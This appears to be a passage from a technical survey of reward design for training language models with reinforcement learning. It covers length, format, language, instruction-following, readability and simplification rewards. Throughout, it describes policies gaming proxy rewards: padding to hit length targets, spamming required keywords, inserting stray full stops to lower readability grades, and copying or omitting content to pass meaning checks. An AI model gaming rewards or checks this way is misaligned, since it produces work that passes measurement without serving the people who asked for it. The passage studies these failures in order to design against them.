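$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n - n_y|$$

where $n_y$ is the length of the output and $\alpha$ is 0.0003. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3. A correct answer would have to miss by more than 3,333 tokens to score below a wrong answer of exactly the right length. Aggarwal and Welleck then trained the resulting model, L1-Exact, a little further to treat $n$ as a maximum:

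$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n - n_y) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

If $\alpha$ is again 0.0003, a correct answer earns 0.5 at the limit, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens shorter and 0.2 if it is 1,000 tokens longer. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, because the length term multiplies correctness instead of being subtracted from it. A group in which every answer is wrong therefore has zero advantages, so training does not favor the shorter wrong answers.

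On mathematics tests, the average length of the 1.5-billion-parameter L1-Exact's answers was within about 3% of the requested length. Overshoots and undershoots cancel in that average, and the root-mean-square error was 18%. The average error was 21% on general reasoning tests and 41% on general knowledge, where long reasoning is mostly unnecessary. Further training reduced the 21% to 11%. L1-Exact was about 1% less accurate than the same model trained without length control, while L1-Max, the maximum-length version, matched its accuracy. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), from the Korean company Naver, describes training with both rewards, for about 300 steps on the exact version and 100 on the maximum, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

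### Length as a way to raise another score

A policy may change the length of its outputs because doing so raises some other reward. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list the emotions of the person in a video clip. They scored the list with emotion wheels, charts that group related emotion words, so that "joyful" could match the human label "happy". The metric ignored synonyms, so a redundant word did not lower the score, while each additional emotion had some chance of matching a label. The policy began to produce long lists full of redundant words.

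Lian and colleagues multiplied the reward by a penalty whenever the number of words in the answer, $m$, exceeded the number of human labels, $n$. They tried three versions:

$$\frac{1}{m - n + 1}, \qquad \frac{n}{m}, \qquad \frac{\log n}{\log m}$$

For a six-word answer to a clip with three labels, the three penalties give 0.25, 0.5 and 0.61. All three stopped the long lists, and the model scored 67.60, 67.79 and 68.05 with them, compared with 68.39 without any penalty. The researchers rejected the strictest version because it degraded the reward during training. Averages over repeated runs were 67.74, 68.05 and 68.00, too close to rank the three by score. The logarithmic version, meant to be the mildest, becomes the harshest when a clip has a single label, because $\log n$ is then zero and any answer of two or more words earns nothing.

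Even with the penalty, the final model was slightly worse than its predecessor at plain sentiment analysis, partly because it still named specific emotions where "positive" or "negative" would have been enough. Image captioning models rewarded for detail may need a length term in their reward for similar reasons.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) at Meta saw the opposite in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. They trained models to reason about whether content broke a policy and then answer true or false. When they rewarded only the final label, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became meaningless. The team had also switched off the KL penalty.

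The rate of factual errors, measured as a check on the result, fell during training, but Liu and colleagues attribute this largely to the shorter text, which made fewer claims that could be wrong. Such a check needs to report errors per claim, or at least give the text's length alongside the error rate.

They then added a reward for explanations within a target range of lengths, and after that a judge model's score for the quality of the reasoning. All the components had equal weight. The table gives F1, a combined measure of how many violations the model caught and how many of its alarms were right:

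| Reward | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Label and format | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Label, format and length | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Label, format, length and reasoning quality | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The steps are imprecise, with an uncertainty of about 0.1 in each direction. Still, the length reward helped only one of the two models, while the judge's score was followed by a gain in both. This is expected, because a policy can reach a target length by padding.

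### Format

A format reward is usually computed by pattern matching. DeepSeek gave its reward for reasoning tags the same weight as the accuracy reward. If each is worth one point, a wrong answer with the tags scores as much as a correct answer without them. But a policy learns tags far more quickly than mathematics, and once every sample in a group has the tags, they all receive the same format reward, which then has no effect on the advantages. For the same reason, a format reward does little for a model that already follows the format. Lian and colleagues found that their format reward had limited impact on its own, because their model had learned the layout from examples before reinforcement learning began.

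The format reward is useful mainly because other programs depend on the format. An accuracy checker that cannot find the final answer marks the response wrong. This is why Feng and colleagues' baseline policies fell to zero on school-level word problems they could probably solve.

### Language

DeepSeek tested its language-consistency reward, the share of target-language words in the reasoning, on a seven-billion-parameter model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model mixed languages more and more when trained without the reward, but kept its language consistent when trained with it. The reward left performance about the same on mathematics and made it slightly worse on programming. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find reasoning in one language easier to read.

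The loss can be larger when the model knows the target language less well. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes training Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics translated into Ukrainian, with a reward only for correct answers. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%, while the share of Ukrainian words in the reasoning fell from 82.9% to 0.3%. The model occasionally reasoned in English during training, and those samples were correct more often, so they received positive advantages and English became more common. In Chinese and Japanese, the same model hardly switched.

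Adding a language-consistency reward kept the reasoning in Ukrainian but noticeably reduced the gain in accuracy. Similarly, in *Think Natively* (2025), removing the language reward improved accuracy but led the model to answer every question in English. Another way to keep the reasoning in Ukrainian is to sample less randomly during training. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 kept 81.2% of the words in Ukrainian, with an accuracy of 65.6%, but *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* rates the language reward as more effective.

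Consistency in one language is also a poor guide to consistency in others. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested DeepSeek's published seven-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. The model kept to the language of the prompt in English and Chinese, but its consistency broke down in languages including Arabic, French and Swahili.

The measured share of words in the target language depends on how the program recognises a language. The Ukrainian experiment identified each word's language by its script, which easily separates Ukrainian from English but could not separate French from English, or Ukrainian from Russian. Even a perfect counter lowers the reward for foreign names and technical terms that a good writer would keep. Giving full reward above some share, perhaps 90%, avoids this.

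### Instructions that a program can check

Users often attach conditions to a request, such as a word limit or a phrase that must appear. IFEval, a widely used test of whether models meet such conditions, contains 25 types, each of which a short Python function can verify. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had fitted their models to those 25. They built IFBench, which has 58 new types, including one that asks for two statements for every question. Leading models of the time that scored above 80% on IFEval scored below 50% on IFBench.

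They wrote 29 more types for training. A program attached one to six conditions to ordinary requests, and the reward was a weighted sum of the conditions that the output met. Training with up to five or six conditions per request gave better results than training with up to three, although IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. Training on a wider range of numbers than the test uses, such as limits of 1 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20, worked at least as well as training on the test's exact range. Scores were lower when the training range did not overlap with the test range.

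Pyatkin and colleagues also used the same checks to pair good existing outputs with bad ones, then trained on those pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no sampling from the policy. Starting from the same model, GRPO scored 89.7 on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7. On IFBench the scores were 30.6 and 29.3, so most of GRPO's advantage was on familiar types of condition.

The next table shows the results for the main model, an eight-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the main model's responses on ordinary requests.

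| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward for conditions only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| With a learned reward model added | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Rewarding the model for meeting the conditions in a prompt raised both instruction scores but cut the AlpacaEval score by more than a third. Scores for mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one or two points. When GPT-4.1 graded the answers against the request with the conditions removed, it rated the original model higher. In an extreme case, the prompt was a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices, with the conditions that the reply have at least 972 words, include certain keywords and use the word "interview" at least five times. The policy repeated the required words in bold, over and over. The checks worked correctly, but they did not cover whether the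 reply answered the question about the flower shop.

The remedy in the last row applies only to outputs that meet at least some of the conditions. The program adds 1 if a learned reward model scores the output above 7, roughly that model's average, and subtracts 0.5 otherwise. This recovered most of the lost AlpacaEval score but reduced the gain on IFBench from 19 points to between 4 and 5. The rule still scores keyword spam above a helpful answer that misses the condition. With a single condition worth one point, the spam earns 0.5 and the helpful answer earns 0, while a good answer that meets the condition earns 2.

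*VerIF* (2025) also combines code checks for conditions such as length with a judge model for others such as style. The model trained with both scored 84.5 on IFEval, compared with 76.2 without the code checks and 74.7 without the judge, even though code can verify everything in IFEval. On CFBench, another instruction-following test, removing the judge cut the score from 72 to 59, while removing the code checks left it about the same.

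A penalty for repetition would have caught the flower-shop reply. A simple version is the share of three-word sequences that repeat an earlier one:

$$1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct three-word sequences}}{\text{number of all three-word sequences}}$$

The reply cycled through the same six words. At 972 words it would contain 970 three-word sequences, only six of them distinct, and the penalty would be 0.994. A text that never repeats a sequence gets 0. *DAPO* notes that overlong samples often contain gibberish and repeated words, so length limits also remove some repetition. But the formula doesn't penalise a text for making the same point five times in different words, and it does penalise song choruses, tables and derivations that carry an expression from line to line. Longer texts also naturally repeat more sequences. The penalty therefore works better as a limit, set well above the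 scores of good texts of similar length, than as a quantity to minimise.

### When a rule is enough

Most of these rules need a second reward for the task itself. They do the least harm when they give all good outputs the same score and add nothing to the score of an otherwise worthless output that passes them. For example, the soft length penalty is constant over the first four fifths of the permitted length, and Aggarwal and Welleck's maximum-length reward gives no credit for meeting the limit when the output is otherwise worthless.

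A rule can be the whole reward if every output that passes is acceptable. This is true of an instruction to copy the third sentence of the prompt or alphabetize a list of names, provided the program compares the entire output with the only correct one. It is not true of "Use exactly three bullet points", because three bullets of one letter each would pass.

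## Rewards for simplicity and readability

Unlike a word limit, a readability score is only a sign of what designers want, which is text that people can read easily. The best-known readability formula is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues published in a 1975 report for the US Navy:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

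The result stands for a US school grade, so a text that scores 6 should suit a reader of eleven or twelve.

### The full-stop loophole

This sentence has 24 words and 36 syllables: "The city council decided on Monday to close the narrow bridge for repairs because engineers had found two deep cracks in the northern pillar." Its Flesch–Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 24 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 11.47. Adding three full stops splits it into four sentences of six words each: "The city council decided on Monday. To close the narrow bridge for. Repairs because engineers had found two. Deep cracks in the northern pillar." The grade falls by about seven, to 0.39 × 6 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 4.45, although the words are the same and three of the four sentences are now ungrammatical.

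Simpler vocabulary alone cannot lower the grade as far. If a writer replaced every word in the 24-word sentence with a one-syllable word, the grade would fall only to 5.57. Adding a single full stop in the middle lowers the grade by 4.68. Samples with stray full stops will therefore often earn a higher reward than carefully reworded ones. If the reward rises as the grade falls, the text with the highest reward is a string of one-syllable words with a full stop after each, which has a grade of −3.40.

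### SARI and agreement with human simplifications

Early simplification rewards relied on human-written examples instead of a formula. The usual measure is SARI, which Wei Xu and colleagues introduced in 2016. It compares an output with both the original sentence and a reference text, and separately scores the words and short phrases that the output adds, keeps and deletes. Suppose the original is "The physician prescribed rest" and the reference is "The doctor ordered rest". The output "The doctor prescribed rest" gets credit for adding "doctor", deleting "physician", and keeping "the" and "rest". It loses some credit for keeping "prescribed".

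Comparing the output with the original matters because simplification is mostly copying. *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Lapata, 2017) reports that 73% of the words in Newsela's simplified sentences were copied from the originals. Newsela is a collection of news articles that professional editors rewrote for several school grades. Models trained by imitation therefore learned to repeat the input with a few trivial changes.

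Zhang and Lapata rewarded their model with the sum

$$r = r_{\text{simplicity}} + 0.25\, r_{\text{relevance}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{fluency}}$$

The relevance score measures the similarity between numerical representations of the input and the output. The fluency score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a language model trained on simple sentences assigns to the output's words. The simplicity score is a corrected version of SARI. SARI works best with several references per sentence, but most training sets have only one, often matched to its original by an error-prone program. An output can then score higher by reproducing incidental wording in that reference. Zhang and Lapata therefore also computed SARI with the output and the reference swapped, as a rough test of the reference, and gave this reversed score nine tenths of the weight.

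On Newsela, the average grade fell from 5.11 with imitation alone to 4.13 with the reward, and SARI rose from 24.1 to 27.4. Human ratings for simplicity rose from 2.56 to 3.10 on a five-point scale, while those for fluency and preserved meaning hardly changed. The model achieved this largely by deleting more words, 8.5 per sentence compared with 6.0 before, while substituting slightly fewer. The professional editors deleted even more, 10.3 words per sentence, but they also substituted more than twice as many as the model.

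The same experiment gives a reason to distrust both measures. Of the five systems that Zhang and Lapata compared on Newsela, an older one called Hybrid had the best SARI (30.0) and the lowest grade (4.01), but human raters gave it the worst marks for fluency and preserved meaning. Hybrid deleted about ten words per sentence and changed almost nothing else.

SARI remains in use for languages that have no better measure. Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion used it to train a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (September 2026). Before training, the model often failed to stop before the length limit. These outputs often had a higher SARI than the same outputs cut off at the right place. The extra text lowered the deletion part of the score, but it gave the output more chances to include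 words from the reference.

Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues therefore added two penalties:

$$R = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{SARI}}{100} - P_{\text{copy}}\right) \times P_{\text{len}}$$

$P_{\text{copy}}$ is 0.5 if the output repeats the original exactly and the reference does not, and 0 otherwise. $P_{\text{len}}$ is 1 for outputs up to five words longer than the reference. For longer outputs it is $\exp(-4\,\Delta L / L_{\text{ref}})$, where $\Delta L$ is the number of words by which the output exceeds the reference and $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of the reference. With a 20-word reference, a 25-word output keeps its whole reward, a 26-word output keeps 30%, and a 40-word output keeps 2%. During training, the share of samples that triggered the length penalty fell from almost half to between 0 and 5%. The copy penalty is much easier to avoid, because the model only has to change one word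 of the original.

The clearest benefit of the reward was that the model learned to stop generating text; the gains in simplification were small. Training on English data raised SARI from 43.3 to 44.5 on 304 Catalan sentences that experts had simplified. Training on machine translations of the same data into Catalan or Spanish produced no significant change. Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues ran each version once and used no human raters, and they acknowledge that SARI agrees poorly with human judgement.

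### Keep it Simple

In *Keep it Simple*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 to simplify text without reference simplifications, using seven million ordinary news articles. For each paragraph, they sampled eight outputs and used their average reward as the baseline. They used 40,000 pairs of original and simplified paragraphs from Newsela only to choose the reward's settings. The total reward is the product of several parts, each between 0 and 1, so a zero on any part makes the total zero.

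**The grade target.** At first, Laban and colleagues asked for a drop of four grades from every paragraph. The Newsela pairs showed that editors simplify hard paragraphs a lot and easy ones very little, so they fitted the target drop $t$ to the original grade $g$:

$$t = \begin{cases} 0.1 & g < 4 \\ 0.5g - 1.9 & 4 \le g < 12 \\ 0.8g - 5.6 & g \ge 12 \end{cases}$$

The score falls in a straight line as the actual drop $d$ moves away from the target:

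$$S = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|d - t|}{t}\right)$$

This formula follows the written description of the method. The pseudocode printed beside it subtracts the grades in the opposite order and omits the absolute value, so it would give an unchanged paragraph the maximum score. Anyone reusing the method should check this line first.

The sentence about the bridge has a grade of 11.47, so its target drop is 3.84. Adding three stray full stops overshoots the target and gives a reward of only 0.17, but adding one lowers the grade by 4.68 and gives a reward of 0.78. A target therefore discourages extreme fragmentation but still rewards a moderate amount.

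**The shift in word frequency.** Common words are usually easier than rare ones. Laban and colleagues measured frequency on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 8, on which "vigorous" scores 3.54 and "strong" 5.23. They took the average frequency of the words that the output adds and subtracted the average frequency of the words that it removes. This difference was positive in 91% of the Newsela pairs, with a median of 0.4, which became the target:

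$$L = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|\Delta Z - 0.4|}{0.4}\right)$$

The score is zero if the difference is zero or at least 0.8. Replacing "vigorous" with "strong" is a sensible edit, but it produces a difference of 1.69, so a paragraph with no other changes would score zero. The target describes the average over all the changes in a typical paragraph, so the score can be misleading for a paragraph with only a few.

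The fluency score compares the average log-probability per token that a fixed language model assigns to the output with the average it assigns to the original. The score is 1 if the output's average is at least as high, and it falls to 0 when the output's average is 1.3 lower. Laban and colleagues chose this margin because it gives the editors' texts an average score of 0.9. A policy can learn to exploit the quirks of a fixed scorer, for example by altering capital letters, so they added a classifier and retrained it after every 2,000 texts to distinguish the policy's recent outputs from real news paragraphs. The classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is real also counts towards the reward.

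The coverage score measures how much of the original's content the output keeps. A program blanks out every word of the original except very common ones such as "the", which removes about 40% of the text. A separate model then reads the output and fills in the blanks, and the score is the share it gets right. The editors' simplifications average 0.76.

The reward is zero if the output is less than 0.6 times or more than 1.5 times as long as the original, a range that contains 98% of the editors' texts. It is also zero if the output names a person, place or organisation that the original does not. This second rule blocks many invented facts, but it also blocks a helpful change from "La Paz" to "Bolivia".

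The reward included Flesch–Kincaid grade, and on 500 test paragraphs, all of the policy's outputs had a lower grade than the original, compared with 87% of the professional editors' simplifications. Only 72% of the policy's outputs had a lower Lexile score, a commercial measure of reading difficulty that was not part of the reward, compared with 79% of the editors' simplifications.

Even the 72% may be flattering. Lexile is computed from sentence length and word frequency, as Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, and the reward contained close relatives of both. Laban and colleagues' experiments with parts of the reward removed show how little protection such a held-out measure gives:

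| Reward | SARI | Lower Flesch–Kincaid grade | Lower Lexile | Length relative to original | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.709 | 100% | 72% | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Without fluency | 0.718 | 99% | 95% | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| Without coverage | 0.695 | 100% | 65% | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| Without simplicity | 0.672 | 51% | 23% | 0.92 | 0.81 |

The policy trained without the fluency reward has the best SARI, Lexile result and coverage in the table, but it wrote broken text. Given a news item about a Mars rover, it produced "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone — 3,000 days on. The of.." This is an example of the full-stop loophole. The problem did not show up in any of the automatic measures in the table, so a designer who looked only at those numbers would have removed the fluency reward.

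Without the simplicity reward, the policy's paraphrase of the item was harder to read than the original by readability measures. Without the coverage reward, the policy left out the planet's name. The quantitative evidence for the coverage reward is weaker, because average coverage was higher without it (0.70) than with it (0.64). Outputs were also longer without it, which makes the blanks easier to fill.

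Laban and colleagues then tested whether the texts helped people. Crowdworkers read news texts of about 200 words, each in one of five versions, and answered five multiple-choice questions about each. They had to resubmit until every answer was right. The results come from 244 submissions:

| Version | Average time (seconds) | Length relative to original | Speed-up adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
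| Original | 174.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Professional editors | 163.3 | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| ACCESS, an earlier simplification model | 188.5 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate editors | 161.0 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Keep it Simple | 142.6 | 0.87 | 1.06 |

Readers finished the policy's texts in 18% less time than the originals, a statistically significant difference, but those texts were also 13% shorter. If time is proportional to length, an original cut to 87% of its length would take about 151 seconds, so brevity alone would explain about 23 of the 31 seconds saved. Adjusting for length this way reduces the policy's speed-up from 1.22 to 1.06, while the editors, whose texts were longer than the originals, reach 1.15. This adjustment is probably too severe, because readers spent part of the time answering questions, and the correlation between length and time was only 0.09. Much of the saving also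 came from one of the four articles, about an iceberg, where the average time fell from 208 seconds to 119.

The simplified texts contained errors that no part of the reward caught. One original reported that a library system had held 54 of its summer camps "virtually", meaning online. In the simplified version, the camps "were held mostly". The sentence is fluent, contains no new names and replaces "virtually" with a plausible synonym, but it no longer makes sense. The model that imitated editors made the same mistake.

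### A fixed grade for medical answers

Doctors and hospitals have good reason to want plain answers to patients' questions, and no original text exists whose grade could serve as a starting point. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, later titled *RephQA*, therefore used a fixed target. Their reward is

$$r = -\big(\alpha\,|\text{grade} - 6| + \beta\rho + \gamma\nu\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the percentage of words that appear in a list of 2,058 medical terms, and $\nu$ is 1 if the answer is trivial and 0 otherwise. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the three.

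Without the check for trivial answers, $\nu$, the answer "You should discuss this question with your doctor during your next visit" would earn almost the highest possible reward every time. It has 12 words and 17 syllables, which gives a grade of 5.8. It also contains no jargon and fits any question.

Nothing in the reward measures whether an answer is correct or complete. Qiu and colleagues measured this separately, with multiple-choice questions that a language model had to answer from the policy's text. They trained three models on 36,060 health questions, using both ordinary GRPO and a variant that distributes the reward over the tokens of an answer according to where medical terms occur. With the variant, the average grade fell by 41.4% and the share of medical terms by 73.3%. Accuracy often fell too. The table shows the results for questions that ask for advice:

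| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: grade | Medical terms | Accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: grade | Medical terms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request for simplicity | 7.89 | 3.3% | 85.5% | 7.64 | 4.1% | 72.3% |
| Request in the prompt | 3.57 | 2.3% | 69.8% | 5.23 | 2.7% | 73.0% |
| Training with the variant | 5.29 | 0.9% | 75.5% | 5.39 | 1.4% | 64.8% |

Training worked clearly better than prompting for Qwen, since the prompted model overshot the target by more than two grades and lost more accuracy than the trained one. For Llama, a plain request produced nearly the same grade as training without reducing accuracy, and training's only added benefit was a further reduction in medical terms. A designer should test the prompt alone before using reinforcement learning.

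The trained model lost accuracy because the reward penalizes drug names and gives no credit for including them. Asked about drugs for high cholesterol, the model named statins but merged the other classes, such as fibrates and niacin, into one vague sentence. Drug names are long, which raises the reading grade level and lowers the reward, and many are probably on the list of medical terms, which lowers it further. A reward for this task needs a component for the facts an answer must contain, or at least an exemption for medical terms that the answer explains.

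### Vocabulary and levels for language learners

Learners of a foreign language have a more definite need than general readers, because official syllabuses specify which words they should know at each level. In *Right at My Level*, Jeong, Park and Yu (2026) collected 43,786 such words in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese and trained one four-billion-parameter model for all four languages. The main reward in their method, Re-RIGHT, is the share of content words at or below the learner's level:

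$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{content words at or below the target level}}{\text{all content words}}$$

The program ignores names and function words, and treats any word missing from the lists as too hard. It subtracts the original text's coverage from the output's. The subtraction has no effect with GRPO, because it lowers the reward of every sample for a prompt by the same amount.

Two further rewards protect the text. One uses a small model to test whether each original sentence and its simplified version imply each other, and it allows one original sentence to become up to four. The other is a judge model's mark for naturalness, with instructions to punish repeated templates. Vocabulary has twice the weight of either. Jeong and colleagues trained the model again without each protection, and measured the average over all languages and levels, with all scores out of 100:

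| Training | Vocabulary coverage | Meaning preserved | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 59.2 | 69.5 | 88.7 |
| All three rewards | 76.0 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Without the meaning reward | 84.0 | 52.7 | 83.1 |
| Without the naturalness reward | 88.6 | 79.4 | 54.6 |

The meaning and naturalness rewards prevent different failures. The policy wrote natural sentences that no longer matched the original when trained without the meaning reward, and kept the meaning but wrote stilted text without the naturalness reward. Vocabulary coverage, the main reward, rose in both cases, so a designer who looked only at that reward would have preferred either model to the full one.

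For English, the trained model reached 81.6% coverage, compared with 77.7% for Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash and 71.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which were only prompted. Its lead was larger in the other three languages. At the two easiest levels of English, the trained model's coverage was only 66.9%, so about a third of the content words were still too hard or missing from the lists. Jeong and colleagues did not test the texts on learners.

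The published failures show how following a word list can distort meaning. A beginner's version of astronaut Judith Resnik's biography called the Challenger disaster, in which she died, the "Space Shuttle Challenger problem". For one Korean passage, the model produced identical text for the lowest and highest levels.

A designer can also train a scorer to estimate the level of a whole text. Mustakova and Sorokin (October 2026), in *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning*, did this for three levels of the European CEFR scale: A1 (beginner), A2 and B1 (intermediate). Their scorer learned from 1,101 texts to reproduce the estimates of an existing Russian tool, and its average error was half a level. They had an eight-billion-parameter model generate up to seven simplifications of each text, used the scorer to pick a better and a worse one, and trained on the pairs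 with DPO.

The choice of preference pairs mattered a great deal. One set of pairs for B1 always marked the hardest candidate as preferred and the simplest as rejected. The model learned to favor harder text, and the share of its B1 versions of science texts that were at the right level fell from 74% to 10%. B1 lies between easier and harder levels, so the rejected texts need to include some that are too easy and some that are too hard. With both, the share recovered to 59%, and with more varied source texts it reached 81%.

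The scorer rated 87.15% of the best model's outputs as being at the requested level. A human annotator who judged the grammar of 60 outputs put 75% at the right level. With so few texts, the true share could be from about 63% to 84%, and grammar is only one part of what the scorer estimates. Still, the scorer's figure is probably too high, because the scorer had also selected the training examples.

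The scores were most misleading for texts at A1, the beginner level. The scorer placed every A1 output at the right level, but human raters gave the same model's A1 texts between 3.1 and 3.3 out of 5 for fluency, depending on the source, compared with at least 4.3 for A2 and B1. For preserving content, the A1 texts scored 3.5, compared with at least 4.7 for the others. The preferred example for A1 had always been the simpler one, and the outputs averaged 3.5 words per sentence. The model reduced a text about the high price of building land in a city to (in translation) "The city is expensive. The houses are close together."

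### How well the formulas track reading ease

Training a policy on a readability formula helps readers only if the formula measures something they experience, even if the policy never games it. Gruteke Klein and colleagues tested whether formulas do this, using eye-tracking recordings from 638 adults, 360 of them native speakers of English. The participants read paragraphs from *Guardian* articles, either in the original or in a version simplified by language teachers. When reading is easy, people look at each word for less time, skip more words and jump back less often.

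The researchers compared the two versions of each text, because comparing unrelated texts would confuse differences in difficulty with differences in subject matter. For each readability measure, they correlated the change in score between versions with the change in eye movements, averaged over about 106 readers per version. A good measure's score should improve more where reading became much easier than where it did not.

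The correlations for most measures tended to be low and were often not statistically significant. These measures included Flesch–Kincaid and other traditional formulas, more recent statistical models, and language models asked to estimate the grade, including GPT-5. Lexile was among the weakest. The results were similar for native and non-native readers, and for whole passages and single sentences. Without the control for content, most of the formulas appeared to do better, which suggests that part of their apparent success comes from detecting difficult subjects.

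Simple properties of words did better: average length, frequency and, above all, surprisal, which is $-\log_2 p$ for a word to which a language model gives probability $p$ in its context. Gruteke Klein and colleagues recommend surprisal for measuring readability, but they did not test it as a reward. It would need a safeguard against repetition, because language models predict repeated text very easily, and a policy rewarded for low surprisal alone could repeat one sentence over and over. Laban and colleagues' fluency score already includes surprisal, because it uses average log-probability, which is average surprisal with the sign reversed, apart from the base of the logarithm. They gave no extra reward once the output was as predictable as the original, which limits the incentive to repeat.

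The results may not hold for every reader, because the study covers adults reading English news and many formulas are meant for children. Ease of reading is also not the same as understanding. The study includes no machine-written simplifications, but if anything that makes the result more worrying for a reward designer, because the formulas did poorly even on texts by teachers who were not trying to raise a score.

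*Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts* (Ehara, 2026) helps explain mathematically what the Flesch–Kincaid grade responds to. Ehara uses topic models, which treat a document as a mixture of topics, each with its own typical vocabulary, and adds the end of a sentence to the vocabulary as if it were a word. Both parts of the formula are then ratios of simple counts, and in a long text these ratios approach values set by the mixture. The grade depends on only two numbers from the document, the rate at which sentences end and the average number of syllables per word.

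Real texts behave similarly. Ehara split 3,021 texts from the British National Corpus in half and used a topic model, given only the content words of the first half, to predict the grade of the second. The predictions had a correlation of 0.884 with the measured grade. The average number of syllables in those content words did nearly as well, at 0.845, and the measured grade of the first half did better than both, at 0.943. On a smaller American corpus, the topic model had no advantage over counting syllables.

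Ehara stresses that this does not prove the formula fails to measure difficulty. The experiments include no human judgements, and a "topic" in such a model also absorbs genre and style. Children's books, for example, have an easy vocabulary partly because they are easy texts. Still, a policy can lower its grade by moving towards subjects and words with fewer syllables, and the formula cannot show whether the text became simpler or only changed its content.

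Because the score depends on vocabulary, a fixed target is also harder to meet for some subjects than for others. In Ehara's American corpus, the main topics ranged from 1.24 syllables per word, typical of dialogue, to 1.80, typical of technical and government prose. At 1.4 syllables per word, a text reaches grade 6 with sentences of 13 words. At 1.5 it needs sentences of 10 words, and at 1.7 of fewer than four. A policy that has to explain a heart condition at grade 6 must therefore either write very short sentences or avoid technical terms. Laban and colleagues' target is more lenient because it is relative to the original text, which the policy has to simplify by about as much as an editor would.

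## Rewards for keeping the meaning of a source text

A policy can make a text easier by leaving out whatever is hard to explain, so any reward for changing a text needs a second reward for keeping its content. Summaries and answers based on documents need one too, even when designers have no other goal for them. The output can make claims that the source doesn't support, or it can omit something important. *Beyond Precision* (2026) calls the corresponding measures factual precision, the extent to which evidence supports an output's claims, and factual recall, the extent to which the output covers the relevant facts. Rewarding only one usually encourages the policy to sacrifice the other.

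### Four scorers and one negation

Suppose the source is "Patients should stop taking the tablets before surgery", and the policy has to rewrite it.

**Word overlap** is the simplest scorer. If the source has $a$ words, the output has $b$ and they share $m$, a common version of the score is $2m/(a+b)$. The output "Patients should not stop taking the tablets before surgery" contains all eight source words plus "not", so it scores 16/17, or 0.94. An accurate paraphrase, "Anyone having an operation should come off the pills first", shares only "should" and "the" with the source, so it scores 4/18, or 0.22.

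**Embedding similarity** compares meanings more loosely. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts on similar subjects get similar embeddings. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings $u$ and $v$, $u \cdot v / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, which is 1 when they point the same way. The paraphrase scores much better here because "pills" and "tablets" have similar embeddings. But the negated sentence shares the source's subject and almost all of its words, so its embedding is usually very close to the source's.

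**Textual entailment** is a model's judgment of whether one text implies another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. A classifier takes the source and the output together and estimates the probability that the source implies the output. A competent classifier accepts the paraphrase and rejects the negated sentence. It also accepts "Some patients take tablets", because the output can omit information and still be implied by the source. Designers can also test whether the output implies the source, as the vocabulary-level model Re-RIGHT did for simplified sentences. This second test does not work for summaries, because a summary cannot imply everything in its source.

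**A prediction test** gives only the output to another model, which must use it to answer a question or make a prediction. For example, the question could be whether a patient may take the tablets on the morning of surgery. The test detects an omitted or reversed detail only if one of the questions depends on that detail.

The overlap scores below are exact, and the other entries are what good scorers should return:

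| Output | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | Does the source imply it? | Does it answer the question correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Negated sentence | 0.94 | High | No | No |
| Paraphrase | 0.22 | Fairly high | Yes | Yes |
| "Some patients take tablets." | 0.33 | Moderate | Yes | No |

A model can game these signals in two standard ways, shown in the first and last rows. It can copy the source, which passes every test, or say less than the source, which passes the entailment test.

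### Similarity and the pull towards copying

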